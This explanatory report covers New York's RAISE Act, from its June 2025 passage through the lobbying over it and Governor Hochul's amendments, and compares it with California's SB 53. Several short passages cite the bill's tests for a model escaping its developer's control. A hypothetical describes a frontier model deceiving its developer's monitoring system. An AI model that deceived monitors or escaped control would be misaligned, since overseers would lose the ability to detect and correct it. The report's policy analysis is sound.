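# The Business Council of New York State and the RAISE Act: Passage, Hochul's Amendments and Signing

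## What did the legislature pass in June 2025, and what could the governor do with it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that places safety duties on the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Both houses of the state legislature passed it on June 12, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it on December 19 on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, a California law of the same year. The rewrite became law on March 27, 2026. Between the vote and the signature, business groups lobbied Hochul over the bill, with technology trade groups leading the public campaign. The Business Council of New York State, the state's largest employer association, has a much broader membership than those trade groups.

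The Business Council is based in Albany. Griffith (2023), then its director of workforce development, described it to legislators as New York's largest statewide employer association. Its own profile, *About The Business Council*, lists more than 3,000 companies, local chambers of commerce and trade associations as members, which together employ over 1.2 million people in the state. Small businesses make up 76 percent of the members. Two older business associations merged to form the Council in 1980. Its first chairman ran IBM, later ones came from companies such as Corning, Pfizer and Consolidated Edison, and the current one is an executive at Madison Square Garden Entertainment. Heather Mulligan, a lawyer and former lobbyist, has been president since 2012.

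AI is a small part of the Business Council's work. Its *Government Affairs Team* page lists AI under Chelsea Lemon, a senior director who also handles antitrust, banking, consumer affairs and telecoms. In October 2026 the Council announced that a new hire, Will Williams, would lead its advocacy on AI and technology, as well as on consumer affairs and financial services.

### From a vetoed California bill to passage

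Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the Assembly, introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, and Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator, introduced the companion Senate bill on March 27. They modeled it on SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener that had drawn a large lobbying campaign from the technology industry. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had vetoed that bill the year before. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis from a firm that tracks state legislation, found the same two thresholds in the RAISE Act and SB 1047, one for computing power and one for cost. Miller (2025), in *New York lawmakers send frontier AI safety bill to governor for approval*, also traced the RAISE Act to SB 1047.

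In a memo accompanying the bill, Bores asked AI companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks. He said the purpose was to lower the chance that AI, "intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all." In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill to seatbelts and airbags. He argued that many AI companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law held them to it, so a company could still gain by cutting corners.

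New York reprints a bill each time its sponsor amends it and gives each new print a letter. Open States' *A 6453* dates the Assembly's print A to May 16 and its print B to June 9. The Senate's prints A and B are dated June 3 and June 9. Both houses passed the bill on June 12. The Senate Rules Committee approved it 20 to 0 that day and the full Senate passed it 58 to 1, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, which also lists Republicans among the cosponsors. The Assembly set aside its own print and passed the Senate's identical one. PRIA gives no tally for the Assembly vote.

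### What the June bill required

Most of the duties in the June bill referred to "critical harm," which the bill defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. The harm also had to involve either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other bills dealt with job losses and biased hiring software.

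Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer had to put a written safety and security protocol into effect before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe:

- the company's protections against critical harm;
- its cybersecurity for the model;
- its testing procedure, in detail, including how it checked whether the model could escape its developer's control.

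The protocol also had to name the senior staff responsible for compliance. The company had to publish it, with redactions where needed to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, and send the same copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Those two offices could ask for a fuller copy, redacted only where federal law required it. The company had to keep its test records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

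A company could complete all of that paperwork and still release a dangerous model, so the June bill also barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose use or release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text did not mention the developer's own judgment, so the attorney general could have argued in court that a release posed an unreasonable risk even if the company had thought it safe. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) described a less strict ban, on releasing models that the developer itself determines to be too risky. The bill left "unreasonable" undefined, but it defined "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A developer therefore could not have avoided the ban by keeping a model in-house.

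Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the same two state offices. The clock started when the company learned of the incident, or learned enough to believe reasonably that one had happened. A known case of critical harm counted automatically. So did four lesser events, provided they gave demonstrable evidence that the risk of critical harm had risen:

- a model acting on its own when no user had asked it to;
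- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves);
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of the model.

The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million over a first violation and up to $30 million over any later one, depending on severity, and could ask a court to order the violation stopped. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue. It would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it.

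### Whom it covered

Under the bill, a model was a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing for its final training run cost more than $100 million at published cloud prices. A model made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" also qualified if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its output, until the smaller one can do much the same things.

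The duties applied only to a "large developer," defined as someone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The bill exempted universities doing academic research, as well as models that were not developed, deployed or operated in New York.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, spends $150 million on the final run, and sells access to New Yorkers. The model meets both tests and the company has spent more than $100 million on frontier models, so every duty above applies. If the company then spends $8 million distilling a cheaper version, that version is covered too, but it would not be if the distillation cost $4 million.

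Suppose a startup in Brooklyn spends the same $8 million distilling the first company's model. It has made a frontier model, but that is all it has spent on frontier models, far below $100 million, so it is not a large developer and has no duties under the bill. An insurer in Buffalo that uses the first company's chatbot to answer customers has no duties either, because it has not trained a frontier model.

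MultiState expected the law to reach a handful of companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Like the Buffalo insurer, nearly all of the Business Council's 3,000 members would have been outside the June bill's scope. Any effect on them would have been indirect, through the price or availability of the AI tools they buy. The Council could still have objected sincerely, but it would have been speaking for AI customers or the state's business climate much more than for regulated companies.

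### What the sponsors had already given up

By the time of the vote, the bill was much weaker than the one Gounardes had introduced. The table compares the March original, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the Senate's June 3 print and the final print of June 9.

| Provision | March 27 | June 3 | June 9 (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit by an outside party | Yes | Yes | No |
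| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety protocol before a newcomer trains its first frontier model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distilled models covered | At any cost | At any cost | Above $5 million |
| Top penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |

The June 9 print dropped two of Bores's four demands, the audit and the employee protections. Losing the audit probably mattered more, because without it nobody outside the company would routinely check whether it was following its own protocol. The summary in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* still lists annual audits among the duties, but the bill that passed did not include them. MultiState attributed the audit's removal to concerns about cost and effectiveness for developers, without naming anyone who had pressed for it, and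 noted that a California expert group endorsed third-party audits the week after the New York vote. Bores's office told MultiState that existing labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct that the employee protections addressed.

Other June 9 edits also favored developers. Under earlier versions of the bill, harm that a person did with a model counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The final text required that those activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and that better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented it. The sponsors also narrowed the cost test to the final training run, so a company's failed or experimental runs no longer counted toward the $100 million.

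By June 3, the maximum penalty for a first violation had already been changed to a flat $10 million. This raised the maximum for companies that had spent less than $200 million on training and lowered it for those that had spent more. Under the earlier formula, the maximum was $5 million for a company that had spent $100 million and $50 million for one that had spent $1 billion.

### The governor's options

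After passing the bill, the legislature still had to deliver it to Hochul. A New York governor has ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, or thirty if it arrives while the legislature is out of session. Those periods start on delivery, and as MultiState explains, the state constitution sets no deadline for delivery. Bills that the Assembly passes first go to the governor on a fixed schedule. When the Senate passes a bill first, its sponsor can ask to have it held, and by long custom the legislature holds it until the governor asks for it. The RAISE Act was a Senate-first bill because the Assembly had taken up the Senate's print.

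Once the bill reached her, Hochul could sign it or veto it. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, and the Senate had passed the bill by far more than that. Under Article IV of the state constitution, a bill the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days if the legislature is still sitting, but lapses if the legislature has adjourned for good.

The governor's remaining option was to negotiate a chapter amendment. In this process, the governor agrees on changes with the legislative leaders and the sponsor, signs the original bill as passed, and relies on the leaders to bring in a second bill making the changes. Nothing legally obliges them to follow through, though according to MultiState no legislature has yet tried to renege. The changes can be technical or can gut the bill. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one in seven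 of the bills sent to her. For the RAISE Act, the follow-up bill in the State Senate repealed the entire article she had just signed and replaced it with a new one under the same number.

The governor can take her time because she decides when the clock starts. In June 2023 the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements, and Hochul waited until December 22 to call for the bill and veto it. The RAISE Act reached her on December 9, 2025, 180 days after passage. Under the ten-day clock she had until December 20, and she signed it on December 19. The sponsors could presumably have forced an earlier decision by refusing to hold the bill, at the risk of a quick veto.

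The delay also let Hochul ask for a text that another large state had already enacted. California had no law on frontier AI safety when the New York legislature voted in June, but it had SB 53 by the end of September. Opponents of the June bill also had most of six months to persuade one official instead of two legislative houses.

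## Who in business lobbied Hochul over the bill, and what did they want?

Technology trade groups and venture capital firms ran the public campaign against the June bill. The Business Council does not appear to have published a position. Web searches turn up no Business Council memo, letter to Hochul or op-ed on S.6953/A.6453. Its name is also missing from the main coalition letter against the bill, which trade groups sent to legislators in May 2025. The Council's state lobbying filings or the governor's bill jacket, the file of letters her office received on the bill, could still contain a position.

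### What the Business Council campaigned on

The Business Council's *2025 Legislative Agenda* has no item on AI. The closest item is support for rules on self-driving cars, with the note "Waymo is pushing" beside it. The Council drew up the agenda in January, before Bores had introduced his bill, so the omission proves little. The Council listed health data privacy as a concern and took credit for Hochul's 2023 veto of the ban on non-compete agreements.

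In December 2025 the Council openly campaigned for Hochul to veto another bill, the New York Health Information Privacy Act, which the legislature had passed in January. On December 1 a coalition sent her a letter, Tech:NYC's *Request for Veto of S.929/A.2141* (2025). Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York's technology industry, signed first and the Business Council second. The 48 other signatories included banks, insurers, chambers of commerce and the YMCA of Greater New York. The coalition argued that the bill defined health information so broadly that it could cover a purchase of deodorant or shampoo. They also expected it to apply to ordinary human resources work, such as handling disability leave and wellness programs.

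On December 17, the Council's president followed up under her own name with *Reject N.Y. Health Information Privacy Act* (Mulligan, 2025), sponsored content on the website Empire Report. She offered Colorado's privacy law as a workable model and wrote that New York's bill would make the state "an outlier and an even harder place to do business." Hochul vetoed the bill on December 19, the day she signed the RAISE Act, and Tech:NYC (2025) said she had "made the right call." A new version followed in 2026, and on July 1 ATA Action (2026), a telehealth group that had signed the earlier letter, asked her to veto it as well.

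The health coalition included NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Chamber of Progress and the Business Council of Westchester, all of which also opposed the RAISE Act. The Council was therefore working alongside the bill's opponents while Hochul was deciding on it.

The Council was willing to request vetoes. On July 30 it signed a request to veto a bill on disclosing who owns a company, published as the Business Council of Westchester's *Business Community Sign On Letter Veto Request S8432 A8662 Beneficial Ownership* (2025). In spring 2026 it opposed two AI bills. In its memo *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)* (2026), the Council opposed the New York AI Act, a separate bill, arguing that anti-discrimination law already applies to AI systems. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), it opposed a chatbot bill that Bores sponsored, arguing that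 the state should give its recent law on AI companions time to work before adding to it.

The Council was most likely silent on the RAISE Act because of its membership. The health bill would have applied to almost any employer or shop in the state, while the June bill covered a handful of AI developers that already had their own trade groups. The Council may also have taken up AI late, since both memos date from the year after the vote. In either case, it could still have spoken privately with the governor's office.

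### The campaign from May to December 2025

Business groups first took their objections to the legislature. On May 12, Chamber of Progress, CCIA, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Business Software Alliance and others wrote to the leaders of both houses. In the letter, which circulates as the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), they objected to annual audits and to rules that applied before a model's release, and said they preferred to regulate specific misuses of AI. They were responding to the original March bill, four days before the Assembly printed its first amended text.

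On May 29 a group of investors sent legislative leaders the letter in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). Ten of its 31 signatories were from the venture firm Union Square Ventures. The investors pointed to more than 2,000 AI startups in New York City and over $27 billion of investment since 2019. They objected mainly to the audit requirement, arguing that few qualified auditors existed, so it would delay new models and give an unproven industry power over what companies could build. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025), dated June 9, repeated the point about auditors. The sponsors removed the audit requirement in the version of the bill printed the same day.

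On June 17, after the vote, NetChoice, whose members are internet companies, and CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. The next day, Tech:NYC (2025) listed the RAISE Act among bills that would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI" if signed. Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the sector wanted vetoes of the AI bill, the health privacy bill and a bill on social media warnings. Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the RAISE Act lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today." It also called the bill rushed, although Bores had introduced it three months before the vote and had shown drafts to AI companies well before that.

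The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the large California venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent the most of any group whose figures are public. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a startup investor, as backers of the push for a veto. According to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, the network had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year. More than $250,000 of its spending went to contracts with lobbying firms. One firm promised "hyperlocal activation services," which included recruiting supporters and running petitions.

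The American Innovators Network also advertised to voters. It spent almost $60,000 on Google ads about the RAISE Act, which Google showed more than 6 million times from late June. It spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook ads, though not all of that money went toward this bill. The Facebook ads ran about 2 million times between June and early August and gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. On its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the network asked readers to tell Hochul to veto the bill.

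The closest thing to an op-ed from the Business Council of New York State was an article by John Ravitz, a former member of the Assembly and chief executive of the separate Business Council of Westchester. In *As Westchester Embraces AI, RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back*, he asked Hochul to reject the bill, arguing that slower AI development would hold back the tools local businesses rely on. Mentions of a "Business Council" opposing the RAISE Act probably refer to his article.

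The AI Alliance, an association of open-source developers, companies and universities, wrote to legislative leaders on June 10 and later bought advertisements. Citing Meta's public ad records, Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the advertisements cost roughly $17,000 to $25,000 and could have reached more than two million people. On the other side, Field reported, more than 150 parents had asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged.

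NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were still pressing Hochul to reject the bill in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their state lobbying money on bills like this one.

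By December, some of the industry wanted Hochul to amend the bill rather than veto it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups were urging major changes that would bring the text closer to California's SB 53, as Hochul's redraft did. This was a more realistic request than a veto, which insiders had told Transformer in October they thought unlikely, especially now that California had a law.

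### How the objections fit the June bill

#### Conflicting state rules

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025), NetChoice's director of policy, began by warning of a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" and wanted Congress to act instead. When he wrote, the bill had few state laws to contradict, because New York would have been the first state to require the safety plans it called for. He also argued that the bill would put companies based in New York at a disadvantage, but a California developer selling to New Yorkers would have had the same duties as a developer in Manhattan.

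The objection became stronger once California enacted SB 53 in September. Most of that law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while New York's bill used a threshold of $100 million in computing spending. Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence, a research company thought to be training large models without selling anything, as one that New York's bill would cover but most of SB 53 would not. New York's bill also required more detail in safety plans. A company could probably have satisfied both laws by following the stricter one, at some extra cost.

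Both sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better, but Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag," and Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists."

#### Liability for what users do

Hedger compared the bill to blaming a car manufacturer when a driver speeds. *AB 6453* (2025), CCIA's June 3 letter to Assembly leaders, used the example of a mechanic who modifies an engine until it explodes. The June bill would have penalized developers for breaking their own duties, such as by publishing no safety protocol or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas both comparisons suggest that developers would have been penalized for someone else's wrongdoing. Only the attorney general could have sued under the bill, so victims of an attack would have gained no new claim.

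The final print of June 9 had also narrowed the bill so that a user's act counted against the developer only if the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. It let the developer argue that another person or factor was responsible. Hedger's complaint about "unforeseen, creative misuses" therefore does not fit the version he was asking Hochul to veto.

His objection that the bill was vague was stronger. It required a developer to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against "unreasonable risk," and the attorney general would have judged afterward whether the developer had done enough. The AI Alliance raised a similar doubt about the new foreseeability test, which it called untested. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable," but that many laws have this problem.

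One objection was out of date. CCIA's June 3 letter had attacked a clause that voided contracts shifting a developer's liability onto its users. The clause was in the March original and the New York State Senate's June 3 print, but the sponsors deleted it on June 9. Eight days later, CCIA (2025) still told Hochul in its veto request that the bill would "eliminate the legal protections that developers currently use to manage this risk." It also warned of lawsuits over harms that developers "did not cause or intend," although only the state could have sued.

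#### Open-source models

The developer of an open-source or "open" AI model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable equipment can run and alter it. The developer cannot then take the weights back or monitor how people use them. AI Alliance (2025) predicted in its letter to legislative leaders that the bill would amount to "a de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state.

The bill made open release harder. It contained no exemption for open models, and it counted making a model available for others to modify as deploying it. It also required developers to test whether modifying a model could raise the risk of critical harm. For example, before openly releasing a frontier model that refused to help with biological weapons, a company would have had to consider whether someone could remove the refusals and what the altered model could then do. A competitor that kept its model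 on its own servers could instead watch for misuse and cut off the user.

The word "ban" still overstates the bill's effect. A company could publish any model whose release did not create an unreasonable risk, and the cybersecurity duties covered only models within the company's control. The investors had gone further than the AI Alliance, warning that individuals and small teams would face prohibitive legal risk if they released open models. But teams that had spent less than $100 million on frontier models had no duties as large developers, either in the version of the bill the investors were addressing or in the final one.

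The AI Alliance's better argument was that providers of free models would forbid their use in New York, leaving local companies to pay for an alternative or use older models. A provider based elsewhere might have done this, because the bill applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It is unclear how many providers would have withdrawn their models from New York to avoid the paperwork.

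The Alliance also called the threshold of 10^26 computing operations a bad measure of danger because efficient smaller models were catching up with large ones. That is a fair criticism, but it suggests that the bill covered too few models. The sponsors had partly addressed this by including the costlier distilled models.

#### Compelled speech

NetChoice objected that the bill would unconstitutionally force companies to speak about the possible harms of their products. Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court in California treated a requirement to give opinions about a website's potential harms as compelled speech. The June bill did require developers to publish their safety protocols. Much of a protocol would have been a factual account of tests and security measures rather than opinion about harm. But it also had to describe protections that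 would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm," and a company could hardly do that without judging the risk. Hedger's argument was plausible, but the California court's rulings do not bind courts in New York.

In *BSA Voices Strong Concerns on New York AI Act*, the Business Software Alliance objected to publication for a different reason, warning that published protocols would give bad actors a roadmap. The bill already let developers remove details from the public copy to protect public safety or trade secrets. The Alliance also called the incident-reporting rules "vague and unworkable," an objection with more support in the bill's text. One reportable event was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user," which could describe much ordinary software. The bill narrowed this by requiring evidence of a higher risk, but companies could have disagreed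 about what counted as evidence.

#### Cost to small firms

Chamber of Progress said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. The sponsors replied that it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models, and the bill's text supports them. The American Innovators Network nevertheless told voters that the law would impose crushing costs on startups and entrench the dominant companies, although the duties fell on those dominant companies.

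Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, from June 2025, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which the bill would have covered. Clark said the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies" and was unclear in some key definitions. His concern had some basis, because a company with few staff or little revenue can still spend $100 million on training. But it applied to a few heavily funded AI laboratories, not to the thousands of startups in the investors' letter. For most of those startups, as for most Business Council members, any cost would have been indirect.

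### How the sponsors answered

On August 21, the sponsors gave their most direct reply to the claim that the rules were unworkable. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, argued that companies could not accept those commitments in Europe and call similar ones impossible in New York. This answered the complaint about paperwork well, but was a weaker response to objections about the release ban or New York's penalties, since a company can sign a voluntary code without agreeing to either.

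After Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) made a similar argument in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act*, calling the California law proof that safeguards were "both necessary and possible." The law also gave their opponents a milder alternative to ask for.

Bores also complained about the lobbying. He told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second that December. Some had offered detailed comments, he said, but certain California venture capital groups had declined to suggest edits and were now trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money." In June he had claimed that Andreessen Horowitz's representatives were calling New York members of Congress to get them to speak against the bill. Gounardes said he had not seen lobbying so intense since his bill on children and social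 media two years earlier.

### The campaign against Bores

By autumn Bores was also running for Congress in Manhattan, which gave the bill's opponents a second way to pressure him. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. In the second week of December, with the bill on Hochul's desk, it began running ads in Bores's district claiming that the RAISE Act would "crush jobs" and fail to keep people safe.

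Most of Leading the Future's fight against Bores came after Hochul had signed the bill, so that part could not have affected her decision. By mid-June 2026 the group had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). That is about 25 times what Transformer had traced to the American Innovators Network. Leading the Future said that it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to lead. Bores warned that the spending would scare other legislators away from regulating the industry.

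Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. Bores still lost the Democratic primary on June 23. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected Lasher, another member of the Assembly, as the winner. More AI money backed Bores than opposed him, and the field was crowded, so his defeat is weak evidence that Leading the Future's ads decided the race.

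## What did Hochul's amendments change?

The June bill reached Hochul on December 9, 2025. That day, her office opened the negotiation by sending the legislature a redraft that replaced the entire bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53. The final law is still based on that text, but over the next ten days the sponsors won several additions, including a shorter reporting deadline and a new state office.

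### The December negotiation

Two people who had read the redraft described it to Lapowsky for *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, in Transformer. The redraft had no release ban, capped penalties at $1 million, and identified large developers by their revenue instead of their spending on computing. One source summed up the governor's position as "Take it or leave it." One also saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it, since the largest developers already had the same duties in California. The main change would have been to let New York's attorney general punish violations too.

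Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), whose reporter had seen Hochul's proposed text, said it removed key provisions the industry opposed. The proposal went further than New York's own technology lobby wanted. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the June bill's wording to SB 53's. Press accounts of the talks do not mention the Business Council.

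One source guessed that Leading the Future, a super PAC opposing Bores, had "scared" Hochul. The evidence is thin. The group's ads against Bores started the same week as the redraft, and he had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect government decisions.

On December 11, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm expected the agencies to argue that such laws burden interstate commerce or compel companies to speak, and thought the federal government might also withhold funding. The order set up future lawsuits,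 so it did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act. She signed it eight days after the order, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026).

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul initially treated the redraft as her best offer, while legislators considered it too weak to accept. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that she had reportedly threatened a veto if they refused the California text. Bores, Gounardes and Hochul kept negotiating into the following week and reached a deal on December 19. That day she signed the bill as it had passed in June, on the understanding that the legislature would replace it.

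Hochul objected in her approval message that the June bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications," though they replaced the whole article. The changes included safety frameworks with standardized criteria, incident reports within 72 hours and a new office to receive the reports.

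In her message, Hochul also promised that if an incident involved a model that an unaffiliated party had altered, the developer's report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. This would have suited companies that release open models, but the final law contains no such clause. A developer could presumably still explain those limits in its report.

Hochul publicly stressed the law's similarity to California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her as saying that the two laws created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states."

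### The three texts compared

The final law copies two definitions from SB 53. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The table draws on the New York State Senate's final print for the June bill and the New York State Legislature's text of the chapter amendment for the final law. For the California law, it draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI policy documents.

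| Provision | June bill | SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | All frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Safety framework | Published protocol, with testing described in detail | Published account of how a large developer "approaches" ten topics | Published account, "in detail," of how it "handles" the same ten topics |
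| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours from learning of the incident, or from reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from reasonable belief |
| Office that receives reports | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) |
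| Ownership disclosure and fees | None | None | Both, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 and the final law also require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What the sponsors won back

The 72-hour deadline was the clearest gain. Suppose a company's logs show on a Monday that its model has probably been deceiving the company's monitoring system in ordinary use, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but engineers need three weeks to be certain. Under SB 53, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only after those three weeks, and then take another 15 days to report it. The final law would require a report by Thursday, provided the logs were enough to support a reasonable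 belief.

The list of reportable events, however, is California's, which is much shorter than the June bill's. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. Lapowsky wrote that developers would have to report only after harm had occurred. That is nearly right, but a model that deceives its developer, as in the example above, can be reportable before anyone is hurt.

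The sponsors recovered their 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applies to far fewer events. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights but has not yet used them. The June bill would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The final law would not require a report.

The changes to the framework's wording could matter in court. A company might satisfy California's law by publishing a general account of how it "approaches" cybersecurity or outside testing. New York's law uses the words "handles" and "in detail," which give the attorney general a firmer basis for arguing that a vague framework breaks the law.

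The new office has more power than its Californian counterpart. DFS, which already enforces cybersecurity rules for financial companies, can write regulations to carry out the law. It may also consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks or supply more information after an incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much narrower power, to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's.

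Under both laws, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

The disclosure and fee requirements appear in neither the June bill nor SB 53. A large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with DFS and paying its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement at least every two years. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of 50 percent or more. DFS can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing, on top of any unpaid share.

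The Business Council had opposed a broader bill on company ownership that July, but the RAISE Act's requirement applies only to the largest AI developers.

Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country." That is mostly fair compared with California's SB 53, but New York's final law lacks an important protection. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks and report a danger. New York's sponsors had dropped their own employee protections before the June vote and did not adopt California's.

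### What the sponsors lost

The amendments removed the release ban, which was the largest loss. A large developer must instead publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model, and it must follow its own framework. If the framework commits the company to withholding a model above some level of danger, releasing that model would be a violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could loosen its commitment before releasing a risky model.

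The June bill's ban would also have covered a company's use of its own models. The final law defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, and relies on the framework and the confidential summaries to DFS to cover internal use.

The amendments also reduced the state's ability to check a company's work. The final law drops the June bill's requirement that companies keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also drops the state's right to a fuller copy of the safety protocol than the published one, although DFS could restore some of that access by regulation. The final law also omits the attorney general's express power, included in the June bill, to seek a court order stopping a violation.

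The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the legislature passed in June. The maximum for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that could face the penalties, that is a drop from 2 percent of a year's revenue to 0.2 percent. Hochul's redraft had a flat $1 million limit, but the sponsors secured a $3 million limit for later violations.

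The amendments also removed the test based on computing costs and the provision on distilled models. Lapowsky reported that the distillation provision was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained models on the output of larger ones. Under the final law, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

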